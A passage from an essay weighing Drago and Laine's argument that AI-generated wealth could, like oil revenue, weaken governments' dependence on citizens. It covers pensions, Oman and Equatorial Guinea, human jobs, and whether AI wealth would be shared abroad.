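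Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Rich democracies spend around 8 percent of their output on public pensions for people who will never repay it through work. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to retire. This suggests that citizens without economic value can still do well as long as they keep political power. Drago and Laine allow for this, since they say that votes and threats matter too, but the example makes the loss of jobs less decisive than the loss of democracy.

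Even some autocrats have spent oil money on their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can take these benefits back, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make rulers fear revolt much less. This is plausible, though no state has yet been in that position.

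Others expect people to keep jobs that customers want a human to do, such as teaching. Drago and Laine respond that parents may still want human teachers, but the government will have less reason to pay them. More basically, economists still disagree about how far oil causes the resource curse, so an argument by analogy with it can't be very certain.

If Drago and Laine are right, countries are less likely to share AI wealth across borders than the treaty record suggests, because a government that neglects its own voters is unlikely to send money to foreigners. Governments that receive AI money could also come to neglect their voters. A payment of $14 per person is 2 percent of Malawi's output per person, too little to replace taxes. A payment fifty times larger would equal the country's entire output, and the government would hardly need its taxpayers. Paying residents directly and leaving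 the government to tax them would keep the government dependent on its residents.
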